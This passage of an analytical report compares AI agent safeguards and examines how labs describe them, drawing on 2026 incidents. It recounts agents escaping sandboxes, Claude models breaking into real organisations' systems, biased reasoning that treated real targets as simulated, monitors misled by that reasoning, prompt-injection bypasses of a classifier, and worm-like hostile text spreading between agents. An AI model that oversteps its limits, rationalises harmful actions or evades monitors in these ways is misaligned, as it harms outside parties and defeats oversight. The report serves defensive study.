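A check is independent of the model only if the model cannot influence the information the check uses. Alderson describes a sandbox at OpenAI that allowed traffic to an entire public storage service and identified permitted destinations by information the agents could change. The agents could therefore influence which destinations the sandbox permitted, even though its code applied the rule consistently.

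Lists of approved commands can have a similar weakness. Willison (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, in the Cortex agent from the data company Snowflake. Cortex ran certain commands without asking for approval because its developers had listed them as safe. Hostile text in a project description could get the agent to run malware through one of them. Willison distrusts such lists and prefers to assume that an agent's command can do anything its process is allowed to do. A sandbox outside the agent then sets the limit, so nobody has to predict what each command might do.

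### Models that find flaws

Persuasion used to be a much easier route than escape, since writing a misleading email takes less skill than finding a flaw in a virtual machine. Models have narrowed that gap. In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported on whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape from an off-the-shelf virtual machine, and concluded that such a machine "is not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*). Even running the machine with a display gave the model more to attack.

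The security researcher Thomas Ptacek thinks the July escape at OpenAI didn't need a frontier model. In a comment that Willison quotes, he says an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable tools could have done the same in most networks, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had more secure sandboxes. If he is right, flaws were never as rare as the argument assumes.

The software bugs that make sandbox escapes possible may become rarer. In *Everything is about to "go dark"* (Green, 2026), Matthew Green, a cryptography professor at Johns Hopkins University, worries that AI will make software so secure that police and intelligence agencies lose much of their ability to hack devices. Defenders are finding and fixing decades of old bugs, and developers are adding AI scans of new code before release. A capable model can therefore strengthen a sandbox as well as break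 it, depending on who uses the model first.

Widely used software should benefit most, because one repair protects everyone who installs it. A company's own setup of tools and connections is harder to keep secure. In a later post, Green quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team who describes thousands of researchers building and changing training environments, so a repaired environment may not stay repaired.

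### Permitted routes

Some leaks happen without a flaw in the code. The Cowork leak went through an address on the allowlist, and the network check worked as written.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions limited which endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying every permission to a particular person, action, resource and condition, and narrowing the permission each time one agent hands work to another.

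A monitor can also miss a harmful action taken by a permitted route. Anthropic points out that once hostile text has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. The company therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this slows the agent down and doesn't catch everything.

### Safeguards that are missing

People can believe a strong safeguard is in place when it isn't. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 involving Nx, a project that makes tools for programmers. Nx had set its package installer to reject anything published in the previous seven days, but it used an old version of the installer that didn't support this setting, so the setting had no effect. A contributor installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. The package stole credentials that contributed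 to the release of a malicious Nx product a week later.

Anthropic's own hacking-test incidents had a similar cause. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, the tests had internet access that Anthropic thought was off. Claude affected real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed, and according to Willison, one incident involved malware that ran on 15 real systems. That tiny share includes only the runs in which Claude did harm, so it doesn't show how often the boundary was missing.

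A missing deterministic safeguard can be harder to notice than a weak probabilistic one. If a classifier misses one harmful action in six, any reasonable test will show the problem. An ignored setting causes no errors and looks the same as a working one until something happens that should trigger it. Testers can catch this by trying the forbidden action on purpose. For example, the shop could log in as the agent every week and try to delete a dummy customer.

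### Less supervision

A strong boundary often changes how people supervise the agent. Anthropic says a tight perimeter lets developers "relax oversight", and it publishes a container set-up for Claude Code so the agent can run unattended, without approval for each action.

Relying on a container instead of human supervision is reasonable if the container works, since people approve most requests anyway. But a company that does this can't count the container and human supervision as two separate layers. If someone misconfigures the container, the agent runs with no boundary and nobody watching. A developer who had a weaker sandbox but kept watching would at least have a chance to intervene.

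### The hierarchy of controls in workplace safety

Workplace safety has a similar ranking, with a longer record of how people use it. *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, lists five levels of control in order of general effectiveness. The table pairs each with the closest measure for the shop's agent.

| Level | Workplace example | Closest measure for the shop |
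|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Give the agent no delete tool and no database password |
| Substitution | Replace solvent-based ink with plant-based ink | Replace the delete tool with one that archives records |
| Engineering controls | Install ventilation or a barrier | Make the database reject delete commands |
| Administrative controls | Train workers and limit access to dangerous areas | Write a rule in the system prompt or require staff approval |
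| Personal protective equipment | Wear a hard hat | Keep backups, which reduce the damage after a deletion |

CDC ranks the first three levels highest because they work without significant human interaction, whereas rules and protective equipment need constant effort from workers and supervisors. The argument for deterministic safeguards is similar, since they work without relying on the model's judgement. CDC also advises eliminating hazards at the design stage, when it may be cheapest. That advice suits agents well, because leaving out a delete tool takes no work if nobody has built it yet.

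According to the CDC, a good engineering control should stop users from interfering with it, need little action from them and not make their work harder. Claude Code's permission prompts needed constant action from users, and CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, makes an agent's work harder.

Even in its own field, the ranking is a rule of thumb. *Navigating the "Safety Hierarchy"*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, quotes Ralph Barnett, one of the ranking's early proponents, who said in 1985 that it was "born out of consensus, not research" and had many counterexamples. Cars and aircraft, for instance, have hundreds of hazards that nobody can eliminate or guard against.

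In one of the magazine's examples, some chain saws came with a guard on the tip of the bar to stop the saw from kicking back at the user. Certain cuts were impossible with the guard on, so people took it off and often didn't put it back. Users who can turn off an agent's sandbox may likewise do so when it blocks legitimate work, and then leave it off.

A warning can also work better than its low rank suggests. In the 1970s, small children were crawling into electrical transformer boxes that workers had left unlocked. Manufacturers couldn't remove the high voltage, because carrying it was the purpose of the box. They added a label designed to frighten children, and according to the article, there are no known cases of a child being hurt by a box with this label since the early 1980s. The manufacturers had also tried to make the boxes harder to open, so the label may not be the only reason.

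The comparison with workplace safety fails in three ways. Unlike a toxic gas in a ventilated room, an agent may spend hours searching its sandbox for gaps. The workplace ranking also has no natural place for classifiers and monitors, which run automatically like a barrier but make judgements like a supervisor. Finally, the ability that makes an agent hazardous is often the same one that makes it useful. A factory can switch to a safer ink and still print, but a coding agent can't do much coding without a shell.

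### Green's discussion of sandboxing

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (September 2026), Green weighs two opposing views of the recent escapes. He attributes one to information security specialists, who think AI labs mainly need better infrastructure and that good sandboxes would have contained the agents. He attributes the other to alignment researchers, who think a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually get past any sandbox, so developers must make sure it doesn't want to escape. Green sympathizes with both views and examines three arguments.

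The first is that the labs haven't tried proper containment, and Green agrees. OpenAI's chief security officer runs a team that handles product security, but the escapes happened in research. Green concludes that OpenAI had effectively no security team with clear authority to secure training and evaluation runs or overrule the researchers. He argues that hiring more people won't help unless they get that authority. He thinks nobody can yet tell whether the models or the infrastructure were the real problem, because the labs did containment badly.

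OpenAI's October exercise, which came after Green's post, gives the alignment researchers some support. Agents got out of the rebuilt environment too, though with help that a model in training would not normally have.

Green's second argument is that useful agents need information. He compares a perfect sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate, through which visitors and packages pass. The walls still force everything through the gate, but security depends on inspecting what goes through. Sealing the agent in completely would also make a test less informative, because the agent could easily tell it was being tested.

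Agents produce far too much data for people to inspect, so another model has to inspect it. Green calls this model a warden and expects it to be cheaper and less capable than the agent it guards. A developer who doubts that anyone can build a trustworthy model would then have to trust the warden. Green cites limited evidence that this could go wrong. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, the model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent".

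The warden's job is harder for some agents than for others. Some research agents at OpenAI need hundreds of tools, and their traffic could contain almost anything. The shop's agent could be limited to sending a customer number and a new address, which ordinary code can check. Green's objection is therefore much stronger for a training lab than for the shop.

His third argument is that today's models are less likely to pursue aims of their own than to obey the wrong person. He cites Muse, Meta's personal agent, as a well-designed system. Muse runs in a container, and the model can't access secure credentials. Outside the container, a classifier evaluates the agent's actions and a deterministic component decides whether to allow them.

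Green still expects a worm to hit Muse eventually. A worm is an attack that spreads by itself, and here it would be hostile text that makes each agent pass it on to the next. OpenAI's agents influenced one another through a shared package service, and personal agents could do the same through email, chat or shared documents. OpenAI has released evidence that models will spread such text, although Green knew of no case outside tests. The worm could spread even if every agent stayed inside its sandbox and used only permitted connections, so better isolation would limit the damage each agent could do but wouldn't stop the worm.

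### The customer-records example

Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 tasks a year and tries to delete a record in one of every 1,000. That makes 100 forbidden attempts a year, and each one that succeeds deletes one record. Assume also that staff make all legitimate changes, so the agent only needs to read records.

| Safeguard | Records lost |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Classifier that misses 17% | 17 |
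| System prompt that cuts attempts 100-fold | 1 |
| Read-only credential, no other route | 0 |
| Read-only credential, but 20 attempts succeed by another route | 20 |

Auto mode missed 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test. A read-only credential does better as long as the agent has no other route to the records. It also stops the agent from overwriting a record with blanks.

The other route might be an old administrator password in a file the agent can read. If the agent used that password in more than 17 of the 100 attempts, the classifier alone would have protected the shop better.

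The losses are also distributed differently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such a password exists and that the agent would always find and use it. The average loss is five records, compared with the classifier's 17, but the shop has a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing all 100. The shop can estimate a classifier's miss rate by testing it, but it would have to guess the chance that someone left a password where the agent could find it.

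The system prompt's result is more surprising, since prompts usually rank last. The 100-fold figure comes from OpenAI's test of a prompt and harness together, so the shop shouldn't expect as much from a prompt alone. But a prompt alone would still beat this classifier if it cut attempts by more than about six-fold (1 ÷ 0.17 is 5.9). This comparison holds only while the attempts come from the agent's own mistakes. A clerk who wants to destroy records, or an attacker whose text overrides the prompt, could undo most of the benefit.

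### Shared blind spots

Every layer has gaps, so developers combine several. If the shop adds a second classifier that also misses 17% of attempts, and the two fail independently, both will miss about 2.9% of the 100 attempts (17% of 17%), or about three records.

Independence is a strong assumption. Call each classifier's miss rate *p* and the correlation between their misses *ρ* (rho), which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always miss the same actions. The chance that both miss an action is:

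*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.17, the shop loses about three records if *ρ* is 0, about ten if *ρ* is 0.5, and 17 if *ρ* is 1, because the second classifier then adds nothing.

Two classifiers that read the same vague instruction could easily make the same mistake about what the clerk agreed to, especially if both are built on the same model. A prompted rule and a classifier can also fail on the same actions. When an agent attempts a deletion despite a rule against it, it may usually have found a plausible excuse, and a classifier may accept the same excuse.

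Adding layers helps less and less if they all have the same gap. Suppose five of the 100 attempts target a spreadsheet copy of the customer list that everyone forgot. The database's permissions don't apply to the spreadsheet, and nobody configured the classifiers or the monitor to treat it as sensitive. The shop loses those five records however many such layers it adds. A backup would help, but someone would have to remember the spreadsheet to make one.

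People can also cancel out a safeguard that works. In an August 2026 report that Alderson quotes, Anthropic says its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A second monitor wouldn't have helped if the same reviewers had dismissed its warnings too.

One safeguard can interfere with another. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that he says got past auto mode 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode's classifier, which had let the program start, blocked the command.

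Layers are less likely to fail together when they rely on different things. A read-only credential complements a classifier well because it still prevents writes to the database when the classifier is misled. This makes them a better pair than two classifiers from one developer, even if each of those scores higher.

### A partial order

The table sets the six tiers against the three sources of harm.

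| Tier | User misuse | Model misbehaviour | Outside attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability removal | Strong for tools and credentials. Users can often supply missing knowledge. | Strong for tools and credentials unless the agent finds another way. Removing knowledge prevents few ordinary mistakes. | Strong, though hostile text can bring its own credential, as in the Cowork leak. |
| Sandbox | Protects what is outside it, unless the user can turn it off. | Strong against accidents, weaker against a capable model that searches for flaws. | Blocks unapproved routes but not misuse of approved ones. |
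| Permission scoping | Blocks what the user may not do, but not misuse of what the user may do. | Blocks forbidden actions but not bad choices among permitted ones. | Limits the damage, but an agent can still use its permissions for an attacker. |
| Classifier | Good against obvious harm, weak when each step looks innocent. | Catches most overeager actions but can mistake a vague request for consent. | Varies widely, and is weak when the attack arrives in the user's own message. |
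| Monitor | Can connect suspicious steps, but perhaps too late. | Good at finding patterns over a long run, especially if the model's reasoning is candid. | Can miss an attack that looks like an authorised action. |
| System prompt | Helps with careless users but not determined ones. | Can greatly reduce attempts, but not reliably. | Weak, because injected text competes with it directly. |

The tiers form only a partial order, meaning that some pairs have no clear winner. One safeguard clearly outranks another if it does at least as well against every source of harm and better against at least one. Having no access to the database outranks having a read-only login, because it blocks everything the login blocks and also stops the agent from reading the records. For the same reason, a read-only login outranks one that allows edits but not deletions.

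A working block on an action also outranks a classifier or written rule covering the same action by the same route. The advantage disappears if the block is missing or the agent can take the action by another route.

Sandboxes and permission scoping have no fixed order because they limit different things. Classifiers and monitors have no fixed order either, because they act at different times. The system prompt doesn't always rank last, since it may prevent more of the agent's own mistakes than a classifier does, though it gives much less protection against a hostile user.

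## How accurately AI labs describe their safeguards

Suppose the company that sold the shop its agent promises that the agent "can't delete customer records". The company might mean that the agent has no delete tool, that the database rejects its delete commands, that a classifier blocks most deletions, or that the system prompt forbids them. These safeguards fail in different ways and at very different rates, so the shop can't judge its risk until it knows which ones it has.

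AI labs build the safeguards, run most of the tests and hold the logs, so outsiders usually learn about a safeguard from the lab's own account.

### What an accurate description includes

To judge a safeguard, a reader needs five pieces of information:

1. The mechanism, meaning what the safeguard does.
2. What enforces it, such as a database, a second model or the agent's own training.
3. Where it applies, and which systems or uses it leaves out.
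4. How often it fails. For a probabilistic safeguard, this is a miss rate and the test that produced it. For a deterministic one, it is more useful to know who last tried to get past it, and how.
5. What happens when it fails, including any alarm, any second barrier and the most damage the agent could then do.

For the shop, the seller could write: "The agent has a read-only login to the live database, so the database rejects any change it attempts. The login doesn't protect exported spreadsheets. We try a deletion every week, and none has succeeded. If one did, last night's backup would limit the loss to a day's changes."

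That description would be false if the login could delete records. It would be unverified if nobody had ever tried a deletion, even if the login worked as described. If the seller left out the sentence about spreadsheets, the rest would be true, but the shop would have no warning of the gap. None of these faults shows that the seller meant to mislead anyone. People often believe a false description of their own system because they have never had a reason to check it.

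### Isolation that existed only in the prompt

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that, across six of them, Claude had entered the real systems of three outside organisations.

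All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines Claude used did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed until the July review.

The description was therefore false, although both companies believed it. The prompt described a sandbox, and no network control enforced it.

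Claude also read the false description, which may have made matters worse, because a model told that it can't reach the internet has a reason to treat anything it reaches as part of the exercise. The prompt also didn't limit where Claude could look for the hidden data. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were part of the test.

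The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's products, as is usual in such tests. The network was open, so little besides each model's own judgement protected outsiders, and the three models judged differently.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and user data from a company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised in every run that the company was real, and carried on |
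| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application after losing contact with its assigned target | Treated the company as part of the exercise at first, but stopped after recognising that it was real |

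Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and contacted the affected organisations four days later. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, so without Anthropic's search the public might never have heard of them.

The first count was too low because the AI agent Anthropic used to pick out the relevant records missed some. The company discovered this in August while collecting records for a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and found a fourth incident. It dated from January 2026, so at least one of Irregular's environments had been open to the internet about six months before anyone noticed.

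In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It then broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records from many kinds of tests and training, and found no other incident as serious as these four.

### Anthropic's second explanation

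In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. The evidence that Claude believed this was largely its own written reasoning.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) partly withdrew that explanation. The company still blamed the misconfiguration for opening the route, but it also found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic acknowledged that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

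The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5, which could recognise the real internet but rarely did so while working on the task. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run, separately and without context, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only a blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it every time from using that route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

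The operational explanation fits Opus 4.7 better, since it correctly identified its target as real but treated access as permitted. In replays, adding more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. One accurate sentence about the limits of the test might have prevented this model's attack.

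Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as grounds for "cautious optimism", while warning that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. The September findings weakened the case for optimism. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Of the nine models Anthropic tried at that point, Mythos 5.1 stopped most often, about 14% of the time, and six never stopped.

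The research model also had no good way to give up. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the original target was lost, adding instructions that the model could quit a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model quit within four turns. This supports the operational explanation, since a better-designed test would have given the model a way to quit.

Both explanations are needed. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But a reader with only the July explanation could reasonably conclude that closing the network route would solve the problem. In a later simulation built to tempt models into similar conduct, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Those rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the simulation actively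 encouraged misbehaviour and the models were right whenever they concluded that it wasn't real.

### Testing a claim about other safeguards

Anthropic also stated in the July post that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. It gave no test results for this claim at the time, but later ran three of its safeguards on records of the first three incidents.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
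|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for hacking requests | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions, so would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have caught the incident |

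The claim holds for the hacking classifiers. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every run, and a single flag is enough to end a session. The classifiers also reacted to the test's instructions almost at once, but this is weak evidence because the instructions described an attack.

The other two safeguards did less well. Auto mode would have done little to stop the research model, perhaps because it is instructed not to block the intended work of a hacking exercise. The offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

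These results show what would happen in a product, but the incidents happened in tests. Anthropic can't just switch on the hacking classifiers during hacking tests, because they would block the tests too. The tests needed a closed network and a suitable monitor. Anthropic has since built monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and found that they reliably catch this behaviour.

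Anthropic deserves credit for publishing results that weakened its own earlier account. It also disclosed a training decision that outsiders could hardly have discovered. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its task. It released the other version, which staff found much more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now says leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

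### OpenAI's tested sandbox

OpenAI (2026) published its first account of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced a security incident. OpenAI wrote that the test ran in a "highly isolated environment" whose only network access was for installing packages through an internal service.

The detail about packages is useful because it identifies the connection through which the agents escaped. Readers learn much less from the phrase "highly isolated," since it gives no measure of isolation and agents had already reached the internet through the same service in May and July.

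In August OpenAI added that it had "tested and validated this sandbox" and that the agents had got past it using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's technical report also calls the environment "secure" in a heading. But the August statement omits who tested the sandbox, when, and against which models. Those details matter because a sandbox that contained an older model may not contain a more persistent one, and because OpenAI had rebuilt the package service only a day or two before the July escape. The claim is therefore unverified, though there is no reason to think that OpenAI invented the tests.

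Previously unknown flaws also explain only part of what happened. The technical report shows that the agents' first message board did not depend on any flaw.

OpenAI filled some of the gaps in its July account within weeks. The account didn't mention that an internal team had seen forbidden internet access in late May, or that on-call staff had let the test continue after an alert in June. OpenAI had labelled its findings preliminary, and its August report disclosed both. OpenAI also corrected its description of the main model involved. On 21 July it called this a "pre-release model", but a week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

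OpenAI disclosed in its first account that it had deliberately run the test without its product classifiers. In August it added that its reasoning monitors hadn't covered the test either.

Before July, an outsider would have found it hard to learn this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches "High" capability, but requires them during development only at the next level, "Critical". Under that rule, a lab can test a capable model with few of its usual protections. A customer who knew about the product's classifiers could easily have assumed that OpenAI used them internally too.

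Anthropic's account of its own safeguards had a similar gap. In May 2026 it published a detailed description of how it contains Claude, including four sections headed "Risk we missed". The title limited the description to three products, so the open network in Irregular's tests doesn't contradict it. But both labs had written most fully about the systems that customers use, and their worst incidents then happened in other systems.

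The labs also differ in how precisely they report which safeguards might have helped in past incidents. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on records from the July incident and found that it would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous actions. OpenAI's description doesn't include the share of dangerous actions the reviewer would have missed, or how many harmless ones it would have flagged. Anthropic gave percentages for auto mode, and these show a serious weakness in one of the three incidents, which a phrase like "a multitude" would have hidden.

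### How the labs group their safeguards

None of the main documents uses the six tiers. Each groups safeguards in its own way, and the grouping affects which gaps a reader will notice.

Anthropic's containment post groups defences by whether they act on the environment around the agent, the model itself or the outside content that the agent reads. It also separates hard limits from tendencies. Of the groupings compared here, this one makes it easiest to tell what enforces a safeguard.

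In an August post, OpenAI grouped its safeguards by purpose. Monitoring detects bad behaviour, alignment makes it less likely, and security measures limit what a model can reach. The grouping is easy to follow, but a classifier that blocks an action before it happens doesn't clearly fit any of the three groups. OpenAI described its monitors' coverage well in the same post, acknowledging that they hadn't applied to every run that used tools and listing which runs they would now cover.

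OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, groups safeguards by the stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI mainly aims to contain models in sandboxes. When its own staff use a model, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely. Once customers have the model, it also has to guard against misuse at scale. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that the system automatically stops a training job if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet.

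| Document | Groups | What the grouping makes clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May | Environment, model, outside content | What enforces each safeguard |
| OpenAI, August | Monitoring, alignment, security | What each safeguard is for |
| OpenAI, November | Research, internal use, public release | Where each safeguard applies |

After the events of July, arranging safeguards by stage is an improvement, because the company must then describe what protects a model before release. A shop that buys an agent would still learn more from Anthropic's grouping, because the shop needs to know whether a limit depends on the model's cooperation.

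OpenAI's October account of its rebuilt training environment comes closer to covering all five points. It specifies that it covers research systems, not customers' products, explains how the isolation works, and reports that OpenAI's own agents broke through it. Including these failures makes the account more informative than the phrase "tested and validated".

Failure rates appear mostly in system cards, the documents that labs publish with new models. Some cards are less useful because they give only a single score for prompt injection. A low rate applies only to the conditions tested. Anthropic's earlier cards had described milder cases of biased reasoning and recklessness. In one, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. But Anthropic's release testing did not reveal behaviour this severe, because before the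 incidents the company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits.

### Safety cases

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use a more demanding kind of description, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

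A safety case consists of a main claim, smaller claims that would together make it true, and evidence for each smaller claim. The shop's main claim might be that its agent can't delete a live customer record. That depends on three smaller claims: the agent has only one login, the database rejects that login's delete commands, and the agent can't find another password. The shop could support the first two with its settings and a weekly test. If nobody has searched the agent's files for old passwords, the third claim has no evidence, and anyone who reads the case can see that.

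OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September, eight days after another of its research models got onto the internet. The company argues for requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft, because models behave in new ways at each level of capability.

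That fairly describes something unfinished. It also usefully extends the idea, since Feakins and colleagues define it in terms of deployment and the July agents escaped before anyone had deployed the main model.

A safety case might have helped in July. The claim that agents couldn't reach the internet depended on the package service not passing on their requests. Agents had just taken control of that service, so someone would have had to defend that assumption in writing before the tests restarted on 7 July. But writing an argument down exposes a weak claim without testing it. The writer might have pointed to the repairs and the rebuilt service, and a hurried reviewer might have accepted that.

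### What critics and outsiders can check

Critics thought OpenAI's first disclosure was too promotional. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". There is some support for his view, since the disclosure stressed how advanced the models' hacking was and invited security teams to apply for access to the models. But this criticism is about emphasis and doesn't show that any statement in the disclosure was wrong.

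Others wanted more facts. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure on the company in late July, when OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clement Delangue asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure. The report answered many of the factual questions, including some whose answers embarrassed the company.

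Most of the evidence against both labs comes from documents they chose to publish. Counting admitted incidents would be a poor way to compare labs, because a lab that never searched its records would have none to admit. Outside evaluators can reduce this problem, but they are limited by the access they have.

Some reviews check little more than a lab's argument. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. A review like this can find gaps in the reasoning but can't check whether a network the report describes as closed is actually closed.

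METR's investigation of the Claude incidents goes deeper, because its agreement with Anthropic covers records beyond the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The two sides can extend the agreement's initial eight-week term. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what METR publishes.

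In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four evaluators. They will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the access much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

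OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. One OpenAI employee called the access deep and said it covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The programme is a pilot, so OpenAI may still keep Altman's promise, but the assessors don't have "employee-like" access now.

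Access to staff matters because some of the most important failures in July were human decisions. From the agents' logs, an assessor could learn that the agents had built a message board, but not that one team had noticed it in May or that the leaders handling the July outage didn't understand what it meant. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents, so the public account of those decisions still depends on OpenAI's own investigation.

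Assessors need a different kind of access to check a sandbox. Before July, an assessor who read Anthropic's prompts or interviewed its staff would have wrongly concluded that the hacking tests had no internet connection. To discover the connection, the assessor would have had to examine the network logs or try to open a web page from inside the test.

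## How product makers and deployers describe theirs, and what the law requires

A business that buys an agent usually can't send an assessor to inspect the company that made it, so it has to rely on the product's documentation. That documentation may describe several safeguards without making clear which ones the maker will fix if someone bypasses them. Microsoft has published that information for Windows since 2018.

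### Microsoft's criteria for Windows

Microsoft (2018) said it wanted customers and security researchers to know which reported flaws it intended to fix. Its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* defines a security boundary as a separation between code and data with different levels of trust. It lists ten boundaries, including those between users and between virtual machines. If someone reports a serious enough flaw in a boundary, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance.

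Microsoft makes no such commitment for "defense-in-depth" features, which make attacks harder but have known limits, though it may fix a bypass in a later version of Windows. Two of these features closely resemble agent safeguards. User Account Control asks an administrator to approve system-wide changes, much as a coding agent asks its user to approve a command. AppLocker blocks unauthorised programs, as an allowlist does.

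A company may commit to repairing flaws in one control but not in a similar one. Windows Defender Application Control also restricts which programs can run, but Microsoft does intend to repair flaws in it. The commitment excludes attacks that use a program the policy allows. Under a similar rule, the Cowork leak would not have counted as a flaw, because the files were sent out through an address on the allowlist.

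A Windows component counts as a security boundary only if Microsoft names it as one. Ordinary Windows Server containers, for instance, share a kernel, and Microsoft advises against using them to separate customers who might attack one another.

Microsoft reasons that bypassing a defence-in-depth feature isn't a direct risk by itself, since the attacker still has to break a security boundary or trick someone. That assumes there is a boundary behind the feature. If an agent runs under the user's own account with no sandbox, there may be nothing else to stop an attacker who gets past the approval prompt. Telling customers that a control is "not a security boundary" therefore helps them only if they can find out what the boundary is.

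### Rules files and command lists

Makers of coding agents now use the same vocabulary, mostly to say which safeguards are not boundaries. The products compared here are Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), and two other editors with built-in agents, Cursor and Zed.

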